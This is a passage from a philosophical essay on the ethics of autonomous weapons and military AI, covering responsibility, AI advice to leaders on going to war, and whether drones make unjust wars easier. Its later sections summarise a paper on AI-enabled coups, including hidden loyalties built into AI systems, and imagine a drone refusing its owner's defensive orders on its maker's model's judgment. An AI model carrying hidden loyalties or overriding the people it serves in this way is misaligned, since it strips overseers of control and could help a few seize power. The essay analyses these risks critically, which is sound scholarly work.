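A programmer may now share responsibility too. In the trial of managers from the arms firm Krupp, Judge Anderson said he could understand convicting a private citizen who had known of the plans for an aggressive war and helped to carry them out. But if the government demands a citizen's help after the war has begun, he thought it wrong to expect that citizen to decide "at his peril" whether the war is justified. He was writing about criminal guilt, but his distinction is also useful for moral responsibility. A programmer who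 spent the month before the invasion training the drones to recognise B's vehicles, and knew why, resembles the first citizen. One who wrote general image-recognition software years earlier probably bears no responsibility.

Walzer's defenders can say that the captain has no influence on whether the war happens, because another officer would launch the drones if the captain refused. This is a good reason not to hold the captain responsible for the whole invasion, but a much weaker one for excusing the captain's own killings. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that the client would have hired someone else. So an instrumentalist who accepts attribution and also wants to clear the captain has to argue that it is not wrong to kill enemy soldiers in an unjust war. This is the moral equality of combatants, and the claim that the drone is a weapon does not support it.

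### Whom may the defenders attack?

Suppose A launches a second wave of drones, and A's nearest soldier is the captain, 500 km behind the border. B's soldiers may shoot down the drones. On the instrumentalist view, this wrongs nobody, since they destroy only A's property. But to prevent a third wave, B may have to attack a person.

The law lets B attack the captain, who is a combatant wherever the console is. Walzer's theory seems to allow this too, since the captain poses a lethal threat to B's soldiers. But B's soldiers pose no threat to the captain. Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, quote Sebastian Kaempf's argument that an army able to "kill without facing the risk of death in return" can no longer justify killing enemy soldiers within the existing moral and legal frameworks. If he is right, the captain has no right to attack B's soldiers but may still be attacked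 by them, even under Walzer's theory, which was supposed to give both sides the same right.

Kaempf's conclusion is too strong as a statement of law, which does not require an artillery crew to stay within the enemy's range. A follower of Walzer can also say that soldiers are threatening because of their role, whatever they are doing at the moment. Walzer accepts, for example, that one may shoot an enemy soldier who is bathing. And B's soldiers might threaten other people in A's army. But if A had withdrawn all its people beyond B's reach, it would be odd to base A's right to kill B's soldiers on the danger they pose. Skerker and colleagues' theory avoids this problem because it bases the right on what soldiers have given up, regardless of who is in danger.

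McMahan's theory treats the two sides less equally. B's soldiers are not liable to attack, because they are only resisting an invasion. A's captain, general and president are all responsible for an unjust threat, so B may in principle attack any of them without wronging them. On most versions of this view, though, an attack must also help to avert the threat. Killing the pilot of a remotely controlled drone stops that drone, but A's drones need no operator, so killing the captain after the launch would not stop them. B would have to show that the attack was preventing the next launch. Attacking the president might end the war or make A's government more determined, and B would rarely know which.

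This theory may make too many people liable to be killed. If responsibility for the threat is enough, the programmer who tuned the drones may be liable, and perhaps the people who built them. Even the retired aircraft engineer in Skerker and colleagues' example might become a target. Defenders usually answer that small or distant contributions are not enough to make somebody liable. This seems right, but it leaves hard cases, such as the engineer who updates the drones' software every night during the invasion.

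If B has no weapon that can travel 500 km, it can't reach anyone it may attack. Its soldiers can only destroy machines that A will replace. Neither theory permits them to attack people they can reach instead, such as the inhabitants of a town just across the border. The townspeople threaten nobody, and the taxes they pay to A's government contribute negligibly to the invasion, so they don't become liable just because the guilty are out of reach.

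### When a machine advises leaders to go to war

So far the president has made the decision to invade without help from a machine. For several years Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics, has warned that this may not last. In a lecture, she argued that military AI changes how citizens, soldiers and states deliberate and how they view themselves "as responsible agents" (Australian National University, 2023). *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) sets out the recommendations of her project on AI and decisions to use force, which Australia's Department of Defence funded.

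Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways AI could contribute to starting a war. Leaders could consult a system that predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a response, or a state could automate its defences so that a machine responds to an attack by itself. Erskine and Miller admit that much of this is speculative. But AI already contributes indirectly through intelligence analysis, and they cite reports that contractors working with US special forces have tested software for anticipating enemy attacks.

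Erskine and Miller mainly fear that leaders will mistake a fluent system for one that deliberates. People already tend to defer to computers, and a president who believes that the machine has weighed the ethics of an attack may defer even more. He might also think the machine can be responsible for the decision, which would let him "off the moral hook". Erskine and Miller say that language models have no judgment or understanding and only predict the next likely symbol. Philosophers who explain the mind by what it does would dispute this, but the warning doesn't depend on that claim, because a machine could understand a good deal and still be unable to bear responsibility for a war.

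An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. If the system is a tool, a president who follows its advice has made the decision himself, just as he would have after reading a map. He can't shift his responsibility to the system, even if he sincerely believes he has. Erskine and Miller would agree, so their warning is about how leaders will behave if they don't think like instrumentalists.

The harder problem for the instrumentalist is that bad advice can excuse a leader even if the adviser is a tool. Suppose that A's president attacks only because a system tells him that B is about to invade. In an invented example, the system raises the alarm in 95% of the crises in which a neighbour really is about to attack, and also in 5% of those in which it isn't. If one crisis in 100 ends in an attack, then 10,000 crises would include 100 real attacks, with 95 correct alarms. The other 9,900 crises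 would produce 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that came before a real attack would be

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

About five times in six, a president who struck first whenever the alarm sounded would be attacking a neighbour with no plans to invade. If his advisers had explained this, he could hardly blame the computer. The alarm would also be a poor legal defence. The main Nuremberg tribunal, considering the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall the Allies, allowed preventive attacks only in an emergency that left "no moment of deliberation".

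In reality, nobody could give the president figures like these. Engineers can show a drone thousands of ambulances and count its mistakes, but wars are too rare and too different from one another for forecasts about them to be tested this way. Neil Renic, of the University of New South Wales, considers two principles that look well suited to calculation, which concern whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success and how likely a use of force is to escalate. He argues that optimism about AI's ability to help with them is "largely misplaced", because no system can overcome certain limits to foresight. If he is right, leaders who rely on such a forecast don't know how much risk they are taking.

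An instrumentalist would call this reckless, just as Köhler calls it reckless to send out an unpredictable armed robot. A criminal court might still have to acquit a president who honestly believed the alarm, because he didn't know that the war would be aggressive. Under the High Command test, a minister who knew that the alarm was false and could have influenced the decision, but kept quiet, might be guilty even if the president was not.

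Lack of time could also excuse leaders. Filler thinks much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, but he warns that rivalry with China makes hesitation look like a strategic liability, which may push militaries to field systems before understanding their limits. A president who has ten minutes to react to an alarm may be blameless for trusting it. The instrumentalist then has to ask who made the earlier decisions to buy a system that leaves only ten minutes and to skip the tests.

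Automated defence could start a war that no leader chose. Erskine and Miller give the example of autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles from two countries whose reactions to each other escalate. Suppose a patrol drone from State A misreads a manoeuvre by one of State B's drones and fires, B's drones fire back, and by morning both countries are at war. The instrumentalist treats the first shot as the act of whoever fielded A's drones with permission to fire. If that was the president, he is responsible for the war, and the attribution and leadership claims agree. But probably no court could convict him of aggression, since he planned no attack and may have wanted peace. State A would still be responsible, because the drones were its own.

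Governments have so far paid less attention to these uses of AI than to weapons. Erskine and Miller point out that the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 asks for legal reviews under humanitarian law, not under the rules on going to war. A state could follow it without ever checking the software that advises its president on whether to fight. They see some movement since then. A document that 61 states supported at a 2024 summit in Seoul mentions the UN Charter and the danger of lowering the threshold for conflict.

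Nuclear weapons are the exception. The United States has repeatedly promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that such decisions should remain under human control. These promises settle who gives the order, but the president may still base it on a machine-generated account of what the enemy is doing. He would then have the same problem as the officer who approves a strike based on an AI agent's summary, and much less chance to correct a mistake.

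## Does replacing soldiers with weapons make unjust wars easier to wage?

Replacing soldiers with weapons probably makes some unjust wars easier to wage, but the evidence for this is thinner than many critics suggest. Critics who raise this objection accept that the drones are weapons, that the captain answers for them and that the drones have no duty to judge the invasion. But the drones spare A's president problems that 100 soldiers could have caused. Some soldiers might have refused the order or deserted, and others might have told a journalist about the ambulance. Some would have died, and enough deaths might have turned A's public against the war.

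None of the four claims is about how many soldiers an army should have, so an instrumentalist can accept all of them and still think it dangerous to replace soldiers with weapons. The danger depends partly on how often soldiers have stopped unjust wars.

### Soldiers who would not shoot

Critics often point to Egypt in 2011. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, writes in *AI weapons systems are already here* that President Hosni Mubarak's fall became certain when the army made clear it would not fire on the protesters in Tahrir Square. Roth thinks Mubarak might have stayed in power if he had been able to send killer robots, which "would have had no such qualms".

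The army didn't crush the uprising, but its conduct was less heroic than this suggests. On February 2, it stood by while Mubarak's supporters and opponents fought in the square, with three reported deaths and more than 1,500 injuries. The next day soldiers began detaining demonstrators in Cairo, according to Epress.am's *Армия вмешалась в египетские протесты* (2011).

Wiener Zeitung's *Die Armee bestimmt die Zukunft*, a report from the same weeks, gives several reasons for the army's neutrality. One, which supports Roth, is that Egypt had conscription, so every family knew a badly paid recruit, and ordinary soldiers were closer to the public than the police were. The others concern the generals. They ran a business empire, received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and reportedly resented Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son, who had no military background.

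Robots would not have changed the generals' interests. If the generals had commanded a robot army and wanted Mubarak gone, they could have chosen not to deploy it. Roth's story therefore works only if the robots had obeyed Mubarak directly, or if the generals would have ordered a massacre but for their doubts about the conscripts. Either is possible, but we can't tell from the events of 2011 whether the generals' interests or their doubts about the conscripts mattered more. Having humans in the ranks did not prevent a massacre in August 2013, when Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in a single day after the army had removed Mubarak's elected successor.

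Examples of soldiers stopping an unjust foreign war by refusing to fight are much harder to find. Major Pfaff won his case in a German court, but his refusal did not stop the invasion of Iraq. Mass desertion helped take Russia out of the First World War, and in 1918 German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle, which helped bring down the Kaiser. These refusals came after years of slaughter, and Germany had already asked for an armistice. They hastened the end of a war that was going badly rather than preventing an invasion.

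A Soviet officer may have prevented a war on September 26, 1983, when an early warning system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* describes how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed strike, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov later said of his superiors, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night", though we can't know whether one of them would have caught the error. He doubted the evidence rather than the justice of the cause, so his case better supports having people check automated warnings than relying on soldiers' consciences.

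Refusal should work better against repression than against invasion. A soldier facing a crowd in his own capital can see that the people are unarmed, and he may have family among them. A soldier who crosses a border knows mostly what his government has told him, and the people in front of him soon start shooting. Dannenbaum points out that refusing is also usually a crime. However, leaders may avoid giving orders they expect their armies to refuse, and historians would have trouble counting the wars this prevented. So the record probably understates the effect of refusal, though nobody can say by how much.

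Roth complains that the governments negotiating in Geneva are discussing only war, not repression. If the main benefit of human soldiers is that they sometimes refuse to shoot their fellow citizens, this omission is more serious than one would think from most arguments about the battlefield.

### People who talk

Refusal usually works only if many soldiers refuse, but one person can expose a crime. The public learned about the 20-second checks on Lavender's targets because six intelligence officers spoke to a journalist. Even if a drone records everything it does, its owner controls the recording.

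The number of people involved makes a large difference here. Suppose that A's forces commit an atrocity and that each person who takes part has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 soldiers take part, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The chance that someone talks is 26% if ten officers launch the drones and 3% if a single captain does. These figures are only right if soldiers act independently, but comrades protect each other and a frightened unit may stay silent together. An army can also choose a captain who won't talk, which is much harder to do with 100 infantrymen.

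*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes this worry about numbers to its extreme. It argues that even dictators need military personnel to use force and civil servants to govern, but that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and identifies three dangers. Leaders of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The paper regards heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

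This forecast is about seizing power at home with machines more capable than the captain's drones. But the first danger doesn't require very capable machines, because a drone that obeys whoever holds its launch codes is already perfectly loyal in the relevant sense. For now, a would-be dictator is limited by needing people to build, arm, charge and repair the drones, and those people can refuse or tell others. The danger grows as machines take over this work.

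An army could also deliberately keep more people involved. State A could divide the 100 drones among ten captains and require each to authorise a launch separately. This would preserve some of the chances for refusal and exposure without putting anyone in extra danger, because the captains would be 500 km from the fighting. State A would still avoid the casualties it would have suffered by sending soldiers.

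### A weapon that can refuse

Another way to replace the check that soldiers provided is to build AI systems that refuse some orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups. Anthropic takes a similar line in the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. According to the constitution, people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and AI could make those others unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic itself asks, much as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

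Neither text treats obedience as enough. But the soldier in Anthropic's comparison refuses to take part in repression, which is an easier decision than refusing to take part in an invasion. The soldiers in Cairo also had the easier decision. The comparison doesn't commit Anthropic to the view that Claude has a duty to judge whether a war is just. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general-purpose models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

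Instrumentalists can reasonably reply that if the drones are weapons and won't fire on a crowd, somebody built them that way, so the decision has moved from the commander to the maker. The American appeals court reasoned similarly when it treated Claude's refusals as Anthropic's doing. On this view, building weapons that refuse orders gives another group of people a say but doesn't restore the check that soldiers' consciences provided. Those people may work for a company that no citizen elected.

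Suppose that B buys its drones from a company in A. When A invades, B's drones refuse to fire, and the company says its model classified the defence as disproportionate. B would have been much safer with drones that obeyed orders. Davidson and colleagues should find this worrying too, since they count the leaders of AI companies among the possible plotters and fear that AI systems could have hidden loyalties.

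Some officials already distrust makers who take an interest in how their products are used. Claude reportedly played some part in the American operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. *Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, a Russian translation of Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker review, relates a rumour that an Anthropic executive then asked a colleague at Palantir, the contractor whose software gave the military access to Claude, what Claude had done. An official told Lewis-Kraus that the Trump administration took this as a sign that Anthropic might be an unreliable partner. Anthropic disputes that version.

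The instrumentalist's reply is weaker against a rule everybody knows in advance. If A's parliament required every drone to refuse to fire on demonstrators, parliament would make the decision and the company would only carry it out. But such a rule would be hard to write. A ban on using drones at home would be simple, but the country couldn't then use them against an enemy that had already crossed the border. A rule protecting "peaceful protesters" would require drones that can tell a protest from an armed uprising, and the president's engineers would configure them.

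Soldiers also disagree with each other, so some will refuse a borderline order and many will refuse an outrageous one, whereas copies of one model will probably all refuse or all obey. A flaw in training could then leave nobody to object to an unjust war, and a president who found a way around one copy's refusal could use it on all the others.

### Would fewer deaths mean more wars?

The remaining check, and the most unpleasant, is that leaders may hesitate to start a war because their own soldiers will die in it. Companies that want to send machines instead regard sparing soldiers as the main benefit. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* describes a Financial Times report that Foundation, an American robotics start-up, was in talks to supply Israel with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for the tunnels of Gaza. Its president, Mike LeBlanc, said that saving somebody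 from having to kick in a door with a gunman behind it is about the highest purpose the robots could serve. Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* quotes a co-founder of the company calling it a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers.

Critics reply that replacing soldiers with weapons may be bad for everyone else, even if it is good for the soldiers. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has called the body-bag count one of the greatest inhibitors of military action. Blanchard and Taddeo explain in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (2022) that he means a country's own dead, since leaders care much less about the enemy's. The philosopher Keith Abney expects robots to make war "less terrible and therefore more tempting".

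How far this applies depends on what the weapon replaces. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, a 2026 Jacobin interview, Sparrow describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until somebody switches on an air defence radar and then crashes into it, and an American missile that picks the most valuable ship in a group. Neither is new, and weapons like these mostly do work that missiles and aircraft already did from a distance, so they remove few soldiers from danger, while robots that clear tunnels would remove many. In his 2016 paper, Sparrow adds that replacing the operators of remotely controlled weapons would save money on training, salaries and medical care. That would make a war cheaper even where no soldier had been at risk.

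In *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, Heather Roff argues that even a state defending itself against unjust aggression is not permitted to go to war if it plans to use autonomous weapons. To keep the case simple, she assumes that the state would send only such weapons.

Roff argues that a war is proportionate only if the good it does outweighs the harm, compared with what would have happened without the war. In the invasion case, B may count only the goods connected to its just cause, such as keeping its territory and independence, and not a boom in its arms industry. But it must count every harm it foresees. Roff thinks B should foresee that fighting with these weapons will make a peace settlement harder to reach, start an arms race and spread the weapons to other states. She concludes that the harms outweigh the good. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, she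 also thinks the other ad bellum principles depend on proportionality, so a war that fails this test fails them too.

Awkwardly, the argument restrains the victim and adds nothing to the case against the invader, who already had no just cause. It also depends on the prediction that B's decision would start or speed up an arms race, which now looks doubtful if Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States are developing such weapons anyway. By Roff's own method, B should count only the harm that its war adds. Her worry about peace talks would remain, but it is hard to see why an invader should find it so much harder to negotiate with a state that destroyed its tanks with drones than with one that used artillery.

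Blanchard and Taddeo criticize the broader set of arguments that autonomous weapons break ad bellum principles by making wars more frequent. They point out that nobody can calculate how one war affects the length and severity of the next, let alone the combined effects of a series of future wars. Similarly, when the Prussian general Moltke claimed that the kindest war is a quick one, Walzer replied that there is no general rule, since a war in which both sides drop their restraint may end sooner or last longer. Blanchard and Taddeo also say that both supporters and critics of these weapons confuse precision with proportionality. These are different because a drone may hit exactly what it aims at in a war that should never have started.

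Their other criticism is that such arguments treat war as a fixed thing that happens more or less often, whereas new weapons change what war is. They cite nuclear weapons, which Walzer thought exploded the theory of just war, and armed drones, which some people think turn a contest between soldiers into something else. They say we should ask "rush to what?" before we worry about a rush to war. This is the least persuasive part of their case, because people in B's border province don't need a settled concept of war to prefer not to be invaded more often.

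They make a stronger case about last resort, the principle that a state must try the alternatives before fighting. Leaders have this duty however tempting they find war. If A's president invades because drones have made it easier, he is the one who breaks the principle. But leaders may break it more often when war is easier, just as a bank that leaves its vault open should expect more robberies even though robbery is still wrong. Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that fears of a rush to war aren't misplaced.

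Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, disputes that replacing soldiers with weapons makes unjust wars easier to wage. He observes that the United States could probably conquer the Bahamas without losing a soldier but doesn't, so something other than casualties must be holding it back. Citing Russia's losses in Ukraine, he argues that governments that ignore the political and economic consequences of war tend to ignore their own dead as well. He adds that if saving soldiers' lives were an objection to drones, it would also be an objection to body armour and field hospitals.

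Wood's final reply is that some wars ought to be more likely. In 1994 the United States and the UN did not intervene in Rwanda, where killers with rudimentary weapons murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. He attributes this inaction to the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before. Drones might have made intervention politically possible.

Rwanda is a strong example, but it is in tension with his first reply. If nineteen deaths could stop a government from rescuing hundreds of thousands of people, then governments do respond to casualties. Wood could say that democracies need no casualties to deter them from conquest and that nothing deters dictators. But democracies also fight many disputed wars, such as the 2003 Iraq war, that are neither simple conquests nor rescues. Russia isn't a clear example of an undeterred dictatorship. When it called up reservists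 in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of men left the country, and it later relied heavily on well-paid volunteers. A government that cares little about its soldiers' lives can still find them expensive to replace.

Casualties are a crude check on war. They discourage rescues as well as invasions, and they often work slowly. The United States kept fighting in Vietnam for years after most Americans had come to think the war was a mistake. Drones would weaken this check, and some leaders would probably use that freedom badly, but nobody has measured the effect well enough to say that wars in general would become more common.

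### Sending drones instead of troops

Wood also argues that autonomous weapons could let a state help the victim of an invasion without going to war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries sent weapons and intelligence but no combat units, because they feared Russia would escalate. Wood thinks sending advanced autonomous weapons could do nearly as much for Ukraine as sending troops, at much less risk. States may sell, lend or give weapons to one another, and autonomous ones need few operators, which helps a country short of soldiers.

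The proposal depends on the classification claim. Suppose that C, a neighbour of B, sends 1,000 drones to the front. C has supplied arms if the drones are weapons, but has sent an expeditionary force if they are combatants. Wood says that present and near-future systems are far too simple to be anything but weapons. That is a sensible claim about the drones of 2022, but his case for sending drones is strongest for highly advanced ones, and it is harder to be so confident that those are only weapons.

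The classification claim is also not enough, because under the attribution claim it matters who launches the drones. If B's captains launch them, B's captains kill A's soldiers with foreign weapons, as they would with foreign artillery. If C's officers choose the zones and press the button from their own capital, C's officers kill A's soldiers, and C is fighting A whatever it calls the arrangement. Cases where C's engineers update the targeting software every night with new data about A's vehicles fall in between. An instrumentalist who wants to use Wood's argument has to say how much of this work C can do before it has joined the war.

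A's president may not care about the answer. Whether he escalates depends on what he believes C has done, and he has an interest in calling it an attack. An aggressor can use the same argument. A could give drones to a rebel group inside B and insist that it had only supplied arms, which B would find hard to disprove.

The proposal appeals to C's leaders because they needn't persuade their public to send soldiers to fight. Critics fear this same feature in the hands of A's president. It helps the defenders here because C's cause is just, but drones would also make it easier for C to fight for an unjust cause.

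### Does buying the weapons make war more likely?

Most official work on military AI ignores this question. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, argues that a decade of writing about responsibility gaps has led people to focus on making systems responsible "by design" and compliant with humanitarian law. She agrees with instrumentalists that responsibility in war remains a human affair. But she traces the word to a Latin root meaning to pledge something in return, and sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those who suffer it and treat them as human beings, not data points. An army can comply fully with the law and still fail to do this. She would ask whether "what we are doing right now" is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make the instruments comply.

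In State A, for example, the lawyers, the engineers and the captain can each check the drones properly, but none of them has the job of asking whether a president who owns 10,000 drones is more likely to invade a neighbouring country than one who would have to send 10,000 soldiers.

An instrumentalist can accept Schwarz's point, since buying weapons is a human act for which people can answer. But instrumentalism directs attention to whoever used the weapon, perhaps years after it was bought. Schwarz's question is also harder to answer than a reviewer's, because Blanchard and Taddeo are right that nobody can calculate how many wars a weapon will cause. The members of A's parliament who vote on the budget can still ask who will control the drones, how many people a launch will require, and what the president has said about the border province.
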